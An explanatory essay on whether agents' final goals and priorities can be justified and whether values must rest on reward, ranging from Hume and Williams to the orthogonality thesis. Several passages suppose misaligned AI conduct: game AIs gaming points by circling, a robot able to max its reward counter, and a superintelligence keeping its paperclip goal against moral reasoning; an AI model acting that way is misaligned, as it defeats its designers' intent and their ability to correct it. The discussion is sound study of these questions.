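# Can a goal-directed system have non-arbitrary priorities, and must its values rest on reward?

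## What goals, priorities, values and rewards are

A goal-directed system is anything that chooses its actions by how well they serve some end. Animals, people, companies and many computer programs are examples. Nearly all of them have several ends that conflict, so they have to set priorities. Moral philosophers have long argued over whether an agent can have good reasons for its priorities, or whether at some point it simply has the ends it has. Psychologists, neuroscientists and AI researchers argue over what a system needs in order to value anything, and in particular whether it needs a reward mechanism, like those used to train a dog with biscuits or a program with points. People often confuse the two disputes, partly because "value" and "goal" mean different things in different fields.

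### A robot with three goals

Consider a delivery robot that must deliver parcels, avoid hurting bystanders and keep its battery charged. It needs to charge its battery because it can't deliver anything with a flat one. A trip to the charger takes twenty minutes away from deliveries but makes several more hours of them possible, so charging matters as much as the work it allows the robot to do. If the robot had a battery that never ran out, charging would no longer matter.

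Charging is an instrumental goal because the robot pursues it to help with another goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Philosophers also call such goals "intrinsic", and AI writers often call them "terminal". The distinction is less clear in people than in robots. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the case of a father who wants his child to do well both for the child's sake and because he would otherwise lose sleep, so his desire is both final and instrumental. The entry also distinguishes means to a goal from instances of it. When the robot stops to let a child cross, stopping is an instance of being safe rather than a means to safety later.

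A priority is the place of one goal relative to another when the agent cannot serve both. Charging gets its priority from delivering. Delivering and safety are harder, and some arithmetic shows where the difficulty lies. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), sets out the usual way of calculating. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and the expected utility of an action is the sum of those numbers, each multiplied by the probability of its outcome given the action:

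$$EU(a) = \sum_o P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

In his example, a sister has pneumonia. Her probability of living is 0.9 with penicillin and 0.3 without it. If her living has utility 1 and her dying has utility 0, the expected utilities are also 0.9 and 0.3, so giving her penicillin is the better action. Penicillin has no utility of its own in this calculation. It is valuable only because it raises her chance of living, and it would lose that value if it turned out to cause pneumonia.

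Suppose the robot can now choose between two routes. The fast route, through a crowded square, has a 0.95 probability of delivering the parcel on time and a 0.001 probability of injuring someone. For the slow route, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.0001. If a punctual parcel counts as 1, a late one as 0 and an injury as minus *w*, and we add these values, the fast route scores 0.95 − 0.001*w* and the slow one 0.60 − 0.0001*w*. The fast route therefore scores higher whenever *w* is below about 389. Better maps or brakes would change that threshold, but they wouldn't determine whether an injury is worse than 389 late parcels. Until something settles that question, means-end reasoning can't determine which route to take.

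If safety were also treated as instrumental, *w* could be calculated from the cost of lawsuits over injuries, but the robot would have no reason to avoid an injury that nobody could trace to it, and people who want a safe robot want it to avoid those injuries too. Another option is to put a further goal above both, such as human welfare, and derive *w* from that. This can work, and people often argue about such trade-offs this way, but it leaves open why welfare, measured in that particular way, should determine the trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes the underlying principle as one of transmission, in which a reason to pursue an end passes down to the means. Such a principle doesn't create reasons, so if there were no reasons for ends, there would be none to pass down.

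### Preferences, utilities and rewards

An agent prefers A to B when it would choose A over B, other things being equal. Utilities are numbers that record preferences, including preferences between gambles, and they exist whenever the preferences meet the consistency conditions known as the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility of 4.3 has no meaning by itself, because doubling every utility and adding seven leaves every choice the same. Ratios between differences in utility also stay the same, so "an injury is as bad as 389 late parcels" remains true after any such rescaling. Such ratios make up a ranking with weights.

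Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the standard account of its terms. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its action in each situation. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward signal, which the learning procedure uses to change later behaviour. The reward function is the rule that assigns these numbers to situations or actions. A value function gives the total reward the agent can expect from a situation onward if it follows a given policy, usually with later rewards counting for somewhat less.

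Sutton and Barto's statement that "Without rewards there could be no values" is close to a definition, because they use "values" to mean predictions of reward. It leaves open whether values in the everyday sense, such as caring about one's friends, are also predictions of reward. Their reward hypothesis, by contrast, is a substantive claim that all goals can be well thought of as maximising expected cumulative reward.

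Their textbook also describes a robot similar to the delivery robot. It collects empty cans in an office and receives a reward of 1 for each can, −3 whenever somebody has to rescue it with a flat battery, and 0 for recharging. For illustration, suppose that searching brings in two cans on average and waiting for people to bring cans brings in one. A search has an even chance of draining a full battery to low, or a low battery to flat, and each step into the future counts for nine tenths of the one before. The best policy is then to search on a full battery and recharge on a low one. Being on a low battery has a value of about 12.4, even though recharging earns no reward, because the robot can collect more cans afterwards. So far, its reason for recharging is the same as the delivery robot's.

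But if the designer cuts the penalty for a rescue from 3 to 0.5, the best policy changes. The robot should now keep searching when its battery is low, despite the risk of needing a rescue. The designer has changed only how many cans a rescue is worth, not how the batteries or cans behave, and that value was always an input to the calculation.

### One step of learning from reward

How does an agent come by its estimates of value? The simplest method in Sutton and Barto's account is temporal-difference learning, which corrects each prediction by the one that follows it. Write *V* for the current estimate, *R* for the reward that arrives, γ for the discount on the future and α for the size of the correction. The prediction error is

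$$\delta = R + \gamma V(\text{next}) - V(\text{now})$$

and the update is

$$V(\text{now}) \leftarrow V(\text{now}) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Suppose a mouse hears a sound, and a moment later a piece of cheese drops into its cage. The cheese is worth a reward of 1, and no reward follows it. After a few pairings, the mouse's estimate for the sound is 0.4. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, the error when the cheese arrives is 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the estimate rises to 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. At the next pairing the error is 0.3, and the estimate rises to 0.85. As the estimate approaches 1, the error approaches zero, so cheese that the mouse fully expects doesn't change the estimate. If the estimate is 0.85 and no cheese follows the sound, the error is −0.85 and the estimate falls by half.

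Now suppose a light with an estimate of 0 comes on just before the sound. No cheese arrives when the sound begins, so *R* is 0, but the sound has an estimate of 0.85, so the error is 0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765. The light gains value from the sound, which had gained it from the cheese. The philosopher Julia Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, compares this with a forecaster who says on Monday that there is a 90 per cent chance of rain on Saturday. On Tuesday the forecaster puts the chance at 60 per cent and lowers Monday's figure at once, without waiting for Saturday. Haas also reports that the firing of dopamine neurons closely follows an error of this form, a finding that made philosophers take notice.

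Haas also points out a gap in the analogy. A programmer decides what the can-collecting robot's rewards are, but no one assigns a reward when a mouse eats. The taste of cheese is a sensation like any other, and something in the animal has to turn it into reward. Temporal-difference learning explains how value spreads backwards from cheese to the sounds and lights that precede it, but not why cheese is rewarding in the first place.

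### The regress of reasons

Reasons for wanting things also come to an end. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man says he wants to stay healthy, because sickness is painful. Hume thinks the man can never give a reason for hating pain. The man might instead say he wants health so that he can work, and that he works for money, which buys pleasure, but then he can give no further reason for wanting pleasure. Hume argues that one thing cannot always be the reason for wanting another, so something must be desirable "on its own account".

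Whenever an agent has a reason for a goal, we can ask for a further reason. This chain of reasons must go on forever, return to an earlier goal, or stop at a final goal or ranking for which the agent has no further reason.

Few philosophers think the chain of reasons runs on forever, at least for agents with finite minds. Hume's followers think it stops, and that nothing rational supports the stopping point. Christoph Fehige's *Instrumentalism* states a view of this kind, on which our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot. Constitutivists also think the chain stops, but they hold that some norms bind every agent because following them is part of being an agent, so nobody who asks for reasons is in a position to reject them. Defenders of value-based theories think it stops at things that are worth pursuing whether or not anyone wants them. Other philosophers who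 think final goals are open to criticism hold instead that reasons form a loop, wide enough to include a whole life's commitments, each of which gets some support from the rest and may have to give way to them.

A chain of goals that ends in avoiding pain shows that there is no further *goal* behind avoiding it, but there may still be a *reason*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) agrees with Hume that questions of the form "what's good about that?" must end in something that "just is" good. Yet it also notes that most philosophers think a thing's value depends on its other features, even when that value does not derive from anything else. On that view, pain is bad because of how it feels, which explains why it is bad without naming a further goal. A Humean will reply that this explanation motivates only someone who already minds the feeling.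 Much of the later debate is about whether that reply works.

The regress also applies to rankings, where it is a more serious problem. An agent could have an excellent reason for each of its final goals and still have no reason for the rate at which it trades one against another. Hume's man has two chains of reasons, one ending in the avoidance of pain and the other in pleasure, but the argument doesn't establish how much pain is worth enduring for a given amount of pleasure.

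### Four meanings of "arbitrary"

The word "arbitrary" has at least four meanings when applied to final goals, and a goal can be arbitrary in one sense without being arbitrary in the others.

A goal may be arbitrary because it lacks justification or because it is contingent, meaning that it could easily have been otherwise. If Hume is right, the aversion to pain lacks justification, but it isn't contingent, since a human being can hardly choose to be indifferent to pain. The robot's ranking could be contingent and still be justified. Suppose that *w* is 10,000 because one engineer was on duty that week, and that her colleague would have typed 100. There might still be an excellent case for 10,000.

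"Arbitrary" can also mean unconstrained in content, so that anything could be a final goal, even counting blades of grass. The orthogonality thesis, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, is about this kind of arbitrariness. Someone who accepts the thesis can still think that counting grass is a foolish way to spend a life, and someone who rejects it, perhaps because evolution or training only ever produces a narrow range of goals, can still think that no goal in that range has a reason behind it.

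Lastly, a goal may be arbitrary in that it would not survive reflection. A man who discovers that he despises a neighbouring town only because his father once lost a football match there may stop despising it. A mother who learns that she loves her children because of evolution, and not because of their merits, generally goes on loving them. Her love is therefore not arbitrary in this sense, even though, like the man's grudge, it is contingent and perhaps has no justification that would satisfy a determined sceptic.

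### Four claims about values and reward

"Values are based on reward" is ambiguous in a similar way. JoshuaFox and TheAncientGeek write in *Terminal Value*, an entry in the wiki of the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI safety research), that if a general AI has a utility function or a reward function, its terminal value is to maximise that function. This moves from how one might describe a system to what the system is trying to achieve. There are four claims to distinguish.

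The expressibility claim is that one can write any set of values as a reward to maximise. The training claim is that agents acquire values only by learning from reward. The motive claim is that an agent ultimately wants reward itself. The identity claim is that valuing something is the same thing as having it drive one's reward system. Timothy Schroeder has defended a theory of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises as the view that an organism desires something when it uses representations of that thing to drive reward-based learning.

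Take a delivery robot that has never learned anything. Its programmers wrote out a complete list of what to do in each situation, with safety first. One can still describe it in terms of reward: award 1 whenever the robot does what the list prescribes and 0 otherwise, and following the list earns the maximum. So expressing the robot's priorities as reward is possible although reward played no part in producing them. (The trick works for a single fixed policy. Whether it extends to every set of values is a real question, and Abel and Ho discuss a theorem that sets limits on what simple reward functions can express.)

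Now suppose a robot did learn from reward, losing points for every collision over a million practice runs until it reliably steered clear of people. Someone then shows it a switch that would permanently set its points counter to the maximum. If the robot understands what the switch does but leaves it alone and keeps steering around pedestrians, the training claim is true of it and the motive claim is false, because reward shaped its goals without becoming one of them. A programmer could also create the reverse case by writing a planner whose only instruction is to make the number in a certain memory cell as large as possible. That planner pursues only reward, but it didn't learn to do so by being rewarded.

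In theories like Schroeder's, the identity claim is different from the motive claim, though the two sound alike. Suppose that a father's love for his daughter consists in the fact that news of her doing well drives his reward system. The reward system is then part of the account of what his wanting is, but he still wants her to do well, and his reward system need not be part of what he wants. The identity claim also doesn't imply the training claim. On this theory, a newborn animal whose reward system responds to milk from the first mouthful values milk before it has learned anything. And if an injury destroyed the father's capacity for reward learning and he went on caring about his daughter exactly as before, the identity claim would be false, even if he had learned all his values from reward.

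### Reasons and mechanisms

Whether priorities can have reasons is a question about justification, while whether valuing requires reward is a question about mechanism. Answering the second does little to settle the first. A child may learn that seven times eight is fifty-six only to earn gold stars. The stars explain why the child believes it, but they don't affect whether it is true or make arithmetic arbitrary. Likewise, two delivery robots might both treat an injury as 10,000 times worse than a late parcel, one because of a million practice runs and the other because of a line of code. Any argument for or against that figure applies equally to both robots.

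Still, the questions are connected in one way. If the motive claim were true of some agent, reward would be its only final goal, and all its other goals would be means to it. The agent would then rank deliveries against injuries by how much reward each brings, which is means-end reasoning after all. Anyone who wanted a reason for the ranking would have to ask why the reward function assigns the numbers it does.

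## The view that reason cannot choose an agent's final goals

Whatever the delivery robot learned about maps, brakes or batteries, it could not work out from that how many late parcels are as bad as one injury. David Hume thought people are in the same position with all their ends. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he argues that reason alone never moves anyone to act and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. His "passions" include desires and aversions as well as emotions such as anger and grief.

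### Hume on reason and the passions

Hume divides reasoning into two kinds and argues that neither can motivate action by itself. The first concerns abstract relations, as in arithmetic. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. The second discovers causes and effects, and these discoveries move us only if we already care about the cause or the effect. Learning that exercise prevents heart disease, for example, changes the habits of someone who wants to live. Hume also argues that only an impulse can hold back another impulse, so if reason can't produce one, it can't resist one either. He concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

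He also argues that passions don't represent anything. A belief can misrepresent the world, but being angry, he thinks, no more represents something than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does, so anger can't be false or contradict reason. We may call a passion unreasonable only when it rests on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or when we choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then the fault lies in the judgment. Without either mistake, it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest uneasiness.

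These examples are all rankings. Wanting to avoid a scratched finger is ordinary, but we are shocked when someone ranks it above the survival of the world. So Hume's argument applies directly to priorities. If he is right, a robot that treats an injury as no worse than one late parcel is as reasonable as a robot that treats it as equal to 10,000 late parcels.

Hume argues that some passions, such as kindness to children or the love of life, are so calm that we mistake them for reasoning. In his view, this is why most people think they have sometimes reasoned themselves out of a desire. When someone stays at her desk although her friends are going out, Hume would say that she does so because a calm passion is stronger than a violent one.

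The claim that passions represent nothing is hard to believe. Anger at a brother for breaking a vase is about the brother and the vase, while being five feet tall isn't about anything. But a Humean can give up that claim and keep the argument about motivation. That argument depends on Hume having listed everything reasoning can do, so it fails if people can also discover by reasoning that something is worth wanting.

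### Williams on reasons

Bernard Williams (1979), in *Internal and external reasons*, distinguishes two interpretations of the statement that a person has a reason to do something. On the internal interpretation, it means that doing so would serve some motive of hers, so it is false if she has no such motive. On the external interpretation, it could be true whatever she wanted. Williams concludes that such statements, interpreted externally, are very plausibly all false.

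Williams counts many things as motives, including loyalties, emotional reactions, ways of evaluating things and unselfish projects. But he doesn't think every desire gives a reason. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic, and the bottle he thinks contains gin contains petrol. Williams says the man has no reason to mix the petrol with tonic and drink it, although the man thinks he does. On Williams's view, people can also have reasons they don't know about.

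Williams thinks deliberation involves much more than finding means to ends. A person can work out how to fit two projects together in time, or decide what would make for an entertaining evening. When ends conflict, they can consider which matters more to them, which Williams says doesn't require both ends to supply some single commodity. Imagining an outcome in detail can remove a desire for it or create a new desire. But all of this has to start from motives the person already has.

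Williams takes his test case from a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family tell him he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and the question is whether he could still have a reason to enlist. Williams argues that a reason for acting must be something a person could act on, so it must be able to help explain an action. The truth that Owen has a reason to enlist couldn't by itself explain his enlisting, since it was supposedly true while he had no wish to enlist, but his coming to believe it could. Williams thinks Owen would have to believe that rational deliberation would lead him to want to enlist, whatever he wanted before. But Owen is assumed to have no motive from which deliberation could lead him there, and if he had one, he would have had an internal reason all along.

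Someone who believes in external reasons can object to a late step in the argument. They can say that Owen might simply come to see that family honour counts in favour of enlisting, and that seeing this is a rational achievement that needs no earlier motive. Williams would ask what makes it rational, and from there the two sides mostly repeat themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) gives the usual reading of the argument: reasons must be able to motivate, motivation needs a desire, so reasons need desires. The entry notes that this gives no support to the conclusion for anyone who rejects the first premise. Finlay (2009), in *The Obscurity of Internal Reasons*, thinks everyone has misread Williams, partly because the argument on the standard readings is "perplexingly weak".

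Tying reasons to desires can also force a choice between two common beliefs. Most people think that genocide is wrong for anyone, whatever they want, and that if an act is wrong for someone, that person has a reason not to do it. If Hitler had no desire that refraining would have served, then on this view he had no reason to refrain, and one of these beliefs must be false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Smith hopes to avoid the choice because he expects that all agents would end up with the same desires if they had full information and resolved their inner conflicts. Richard Joyce replies that the desires they ended up with would depend on the ones they had at the start.

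### Coherent eccentrics

Sharon Street agrees with Joyce and accepts the implications. She is a constructivist in the sense that she thinks an agent's reasons are whatever follows from the agent's own evaluative judgments. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy*, an article critical of her view, illustrates it with a woman who judges that she must get to Rome immediately. Only a plane will get her there in time, so on this view she has a reason to take one even if she hasn't noticed that fact.

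Allan Gibbard imagines a version of the emperor Caligula who judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. This judgment is consistent with his other judgments and with the facts. He doesn't secretly value kindness, and further thought would make him better at torture without changing his goal. Street calls agents like this "ideally coherent eccentrics", and her view seems to imply that he does have a reason to torture people. The rest of us have reasons to stop him, but those come from our values.

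A milder case is Derek Parfit's man with "future-Tuesday indifference", who cares about pain normally except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls him irrational, and Street defends him. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, reports a complication that Street noticed. If the man starts to mind the pain when Tuesday begins, his Monday self and his Tuesday self are effectively in conflict, because one plans the other's agony. Some of his apparent irrationality may come from that conflict and not from the strangeness of his aim.

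Street's view also provides a way to rank goals. A woman judges that she has conclusive reason to eat a bowl of chili, and also to lead a long and healthy life, but the chili contains nuts, which she is allergic to. According to Street, health takes priority because it is more deeply hers, in that it supports, and is supported by, many other things she thinks she has reason to do. This makes the priority justified, at least by her own standards.

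The article on indeterminacy presents a case where Street's account seems to supply no reason for a choice. Someone at a café judges that she ought to have the soup over the salad, and also the salad over the soup, and she holds neither judgment deeply. On Street's account, two judgments that flatly conflict don't count as judgments, so the woman seems to have no reason to choose either lunch, even if both are tasty and cheap. The choice of lunch hardly matters, but someone torn in the same way between two goals equally central to her life would be in the same position, and those are the priorities for which people most want reasons.

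### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) proposed a version of this view for machines, called the orthogonality thesis. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning. Under this thesis, an AI could excel at all three and still have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible.

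Bostrom adds some qualifications. Complicated goals take up memory, so a very simple system might be unable to have them. A goal may also have to be connected to an agent's decision-making to count as the agent's goal. A mind that urgently wants to be stupid, and can modify itself, may not stay intelligent for long. Finally, a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible without being easy to build.

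If Hume is right that beliefs alone can't motivate, then an AI won't acquire new final goals just by learning more truths as it becomes cleverer. But Bostrom thinks his thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong. An AI might have other desires strong enough to override any motivating belief, it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring such beliefs, or its design might be so alien that it had nothing like beliefs and desires. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, points out that he relies heavily on final goals being stable and overwhelming. *The Domain of Orthogonality*, a forum post, objects that if moral truths are self-motivating, a large part of the range of combinations of intelligence and final goals is impossible. That follows only if high intelligence guarantees a full grasp of moral truths, which Bostrom doesn't grant.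 He suggests that an agent could be a superb planner and lack whatever other faculty such a grasp requires.

### Armstrong's argument for the thesis

Bostrom argues for his thesis only briefly. Stuart Armstrong defends it at length in *General Purpose Intelligence*, but first admits that it is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay efficient for long, and a goal that took five planets' worth of material to describe would cripple any agent that had it. So he sets aside goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are unmanageably complex, and asks whether highly intelligent agents could have more or less any other goal.

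Armstrong starts with AIXI, a mathematical description of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it is given, in theory about as well as any agent could. AIXI can't run on a real computer, so he imagines asking an agent like it to design an AI that could exist in our world and would serve its goal, such as making paperclips. Anyone who thinks this must fail has to believe that no training scheme or evolutionary history could produce an efficient agent with that goal. They also have to believe that a rich and highly motivated human society couldn't achieve the goal, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about people.

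Armstrong then considers whether we could build such agents with human-level ability. Some AI designs have a separate utility function, which a programmer could replace with another. For other designs, he relies on the range of human goals, from those of saints to those of serial killers, since a digital copy of a person would presumably want what that person wants. To go beyond the human range, he suggests combining two parts in one machine. One part cares above all about its own survival, and the other punishes it unless it makes progress towards some measurable goal.

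This trick gives only limited support to claims about final goals, because the threatened part still wants to survive and makes paperclips only as a means. Armstrong replies that a part resembling a human would soon adopt the imposed goal as its own, but that is a guess about psychology. However, the whole machine would pass his looser test, on which an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions.

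The remaining case is superintelligence, where the process of building the AI might push every design towards the same few goals, which Armstrong calls convergence. He argues that builders who have a goal will want their AI to share it and will work to prevent any drift, so convergence requires them all to fail, even when they know about the danger. He also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If an ordinary AI with the goal of making paperclips could query the oracle about the outcome of each possible plan, the two together would be a superintelligent paperclip-maker. So if superintelligence can't be combined with that goal, nobody can build an oracle either.

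Armstrong concedes that his argument about builders is weaker against the narrower claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach, since this is more plausible than the claim that nearly all goals are. The oracle is still a problem for the narrower claim, because an ordinary AI with one of the supposedly unreachable goals could consult the oracle too. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for AIs that people could build, only that high intelligence puts very little constraint on what goals such an AI might have. Several of his constructions also need a goal that a machine can measure, so they suit goals about paperclips better than goals about friendship.

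### Knowing what is right and not caring

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals as people do, and Peter Railton suspects that moral learning and other kinds of learning depend on each other. Leonard Dung replies in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the thesis separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence whose final goal is to make paperclips might write the best ethics papers in the world and never act on them. It could reconsider its goal, but changing it would probably mean fewer paperclips, so it would normally have no motive to change it.

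But people do revise their final goals. Dung suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This suggestion is hard to accept if people also care about their friends for the friends' own sake. He also suggests, more plausibly, that training may fix an AI's goals independently of its reasoning, even if nothing similar happens in humans.

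Olle Häggström gives a different argument, which has three premises: there are objective moral truths, we can know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know the moral truths and be motivated to follow them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the first premise, and 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards the third.

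Dung grants that link in its strongest form and argues that it concerns only what we should *call* a sincere moral judgment. If an ethics professor is completely unmoved by what he teaches, a believer in the link will say that he doesn't genuinely judge that cruelty is wrong, but he is just as clever as before. Likewise, an AI could announce that killing is wrong and then turn everyone into paperclips, and we would only have to deny that it had made a sincere moral judgment.

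Dung also appeals to reinforcement learning. Developers can train systems to excel at almost any reward function, including badly chosen ones. For example, some game-playing AIs have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever. He infers that a system's goals and its skill can vary independently. This inference assumes that the reward function determines the final goal, which is easier to accept because he treats goals as patterns in behaviour. The delivery robot that leaves its points switch alone is a reason to doubt that assumption. Dung also leaves open whether every reward function could produce the ability to handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks. If only some could, that ability would limit which final goals an AI could have.

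### How much follows for priorities

The orthogonality thesis allows that an AI's goals may be predictable and that some goals are more likely than others. Bostrom thinks we can often predict an AI's goals from its designers' intentions, or from the human brain it was copied from, and that almost any final goal would give it reason to preserve itself. Armstrong is concerned with which agents are possible, and he expects real developers to aim at a narrow range of goals. A mother can also accept the thesis and still have every reason, given what she cares about, to put her children before paperclips.

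Bostrom's thesis also doesn't show that no ranking is better justified than another. A machine that puts counting sand above human life could exist, but so could a clever person who believes the moon landings were faked, and nobody concludes from this that the evidence is evenly balanced. A Humean may answer that false beliefs eventually frustrate the believer, as when a robot with a bad map drives into a wall, while a robot that cares little about injuries can run people over and still achieve its goals. Yet a false belief about the number of stones on a distant planet may never frustrate anyone, and it is still false. To conclude that no ranking can be wrong, a Humean needs Hume's or Williams's arguments. The possibility of strange agents adds little to them, and Bostrom accepts that his thesis is compatible with objective moral facts.

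The thesis depends on what "intelligence" means. If the word included wisdom about ends, a supremely intelligent sand-counter might be a contradiction in terms. Bostrom chose a narrower meaning, skill at reaching given ends, because he wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and it is a sensible choice for that purpose. The thesis still has content under this definition, since skill at planning might bring certain goals with it, as Railton suspects. But because the definition leaves out wisdom about ends, the thesis can't be cited as a discovery that reason cannot guide the choice of ends.

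Humeans think some priorities are more defensible than others. Someone who deliberates as Williams describes may find that a priority rested on a false belief or a failure of imagination, and Street can explain why health outranks chili for the woman with the allergy. People can usually defend a priority by appealing to their many other concerns, but the delivery robot can't because it has only two final goals. Humeans deny, however, that anyone could justify a priority to an agent who shares none of the concerns behind it. They therefore accept that our starting points are contingent and lack that kind of justification, though many would survive reflection. They still hold that an agent should take the means to its ends, and Christine Korsgaard objects that this rule needs a justification too.

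## The view that being an agent already fixes some priorities

Humeans accept one rule for every agent, whatever it wants: take the means to your ends. Constitutivists explain this rule by saying that following it is part of what it is to act. Many of them think the nature of action also supports stronger rules, including some about which ends should come first.

### Actions and chess moves

Paakkunainen (2018) explains the idea with chess in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*. The rules about how the pieces move, together with the aim of checkmate, make chess the game it is. They also set a standard for moves, since a move is better, as a chess move, the closer it brings the player to checkmate. Nobody has to add a separate rule that checkmate is desirable in chess.

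People can stop playing chess, but constitutivists think nobody can stop acting, since even resolving to sit still and do nothing is an action. They also think that action, like chess, has a built-in aim. If both claims are true, every agent has that aim, and we can judge every agent's choices by how well they achieve it. An agent must be able to have the aim and still fall short of it, or acting badly would be impossible.

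According to *Rescuing Nietzsche from Constitutivism*, the philosopher Paul Katsafanas calls norms universal if they apply to all agents, and authoritative if they apply regardless of an agent's preferences, goals and character. Constitutivists want norms that are both. Such norms would apply even to Gibbard's Caligula, who has no desire that kindness would help satisfy.

### Three accounts of what action aims at

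Christine Korsgaard thinks that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent. An action comes from the person as a whole, unlike a twitch, which only happens to them. Suppose a woman wants to finish a report and also wants to go to the pub. If her stronger wish determines what she does, she has no more acted than a leaf blown along by the stronger of two winds. She has to choose between the wishes, and Korsgaard thinks this requires a principle that she could will everyone to follow, as Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative demands. Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he doesn't intend to keep. If everyone short of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't will that everyone follow his principle and also expect to get the loan.

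David Velleman thinks agents aim to make sense of themselves. He imagines a man walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly can't remember what he is doing there, and who stops until he remembers. On Velleman's view, a drive to understand what we are doing influences everything we do. It operates alongside our other desires, affecting which of them we pursue and how we fit them together. Because of this drive, agents should do what makes most sense, given what they want and what they know about themselves.

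Katsafanas takes his account from Friedrich Nietzsche and argues that action has two aims. The first, which he calls activity, is for the agent to approve of what she is doing in a way that would last if she knew more about where her motives came from. This is close to the last of the four senses of "arbitrary", since a grudge that vanishes once its owner learns its origin fails the test. The second aim is to meet resistance and overcome it, as climbers and novelists do. A review of Katsafanas's later book *The Nietzschean Self* calls this second claim "rather incredible", and someone scratching an itch does not seem to want to overcome any resistance.

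Some versions of this view are less ambitious. As Paakkunainen reports, James Dreier thinks that to be an agent is to be disposed to take what one believes are the means to one's ends. Michael Smith thinks the function of an agent is to satisfy its desires. He adds that an agent that did this perfectly would have certain further desires, which would lead it to act in recognisably moral ways.

### Whether the means-end rule needs required ends

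Korsgaard (2008) also argues directly against Humeans. In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, she claims that the means-end rule binds us only if there are some ends we must have. If she is right, Humeans can't keep the means-end rule as the only requirement of practical reason.

Korsgaard argues that Humeans can't explain how the rule that we should take the means to our ends could guide anyone. Consider a man with toothache who wants to be rid of it, knows a dentist could cure it, and stays at home. He seems to have failed to take the means to his end. But if his end is whatever he most wants, then perhaps he most wants to avoid the drill, and staying at home achieves that. Whatever he did, we could find an end that he was successfully pursuing, so nobody could break the rule, and a rule that nobody can break doesn't guide anyone. We can fault him only if he is committed to an end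 even while he isn't pursuing it, and Korsgaard thinks such a commitment can't just be another desire.

Humeans can reply with Hume's distinction between calm and violent passions. The man may steadily want his teeth to be healthy, and then panic on the morning of the appointment. If his end is what he steadily wants, he can fail to pursue it and so break the rule. Korsgaard would then ask why the steady desire should take priority. Giving it priority favours some desires over others, which goes beyond a rule about means.

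Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, agrees with Korsgaard that desires and beliefs aren't enough to explain action, and that agents have a separate capacity for choice. But he doubts that choosing an end involves endorsing it. A burglar who thinks burglary is wrong can still be skilled at breaking in, and once he has chosen to rob a house, he makes a mistake if he leaves his tools behind. So the rule that agents should take the means to their ends may depend on their having chosen those ends, but it doesn't follow that there are ends every agent must choose.

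Dreier's account is a further problem for Korsgaard's conclusion. If taking the means to one's ends is what makes something an agent, then the means-end rule has the sort of ground that constitutivists look for, without committing agents to any particular end. Alternatively, Humeans can say that the rule needs no ground, as the title of *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality* (2001) suggests. Korsgaard may well be right that the rule involves more than desire, but the extra element could be a choice or a disposition, and neither would give the man with toothache an end that he shares with every other agent.

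### Why be an agent?

The best-known objection to constitutivism is that even if action has an aim, one can still ask why anyone should care. In *Agency, shmagency*, Enoch (2006) imagines a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim that all agents are supposed to have. If Korsgaard tells the shmagent that it can't act without trying to unify itself, it can reply that it doesn't mind and will perform "shmactions", which are just like actions except that they lack this aim.

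Enoch argues that we have a reason to make good chess moves only if we have a reason to play chess. It isn't enough that we are already playing, or even that we can't stop. Paakkunainen illustrates this with a man who invents a game of stealing food from children and then finds that he can't stop playing. The rules determine which thefts are skilful, but they don't give him a reason to steal. Likewise, Enoch thinks, the standards of agency matter only if there is some independent reason to be an agent. And if there is, it doesn't come from agency, so constitutivism can't fully explain where reasons come from. In a later article, he writes that being built into an activity doesn't give a standard "normatively non-arbitrary status".

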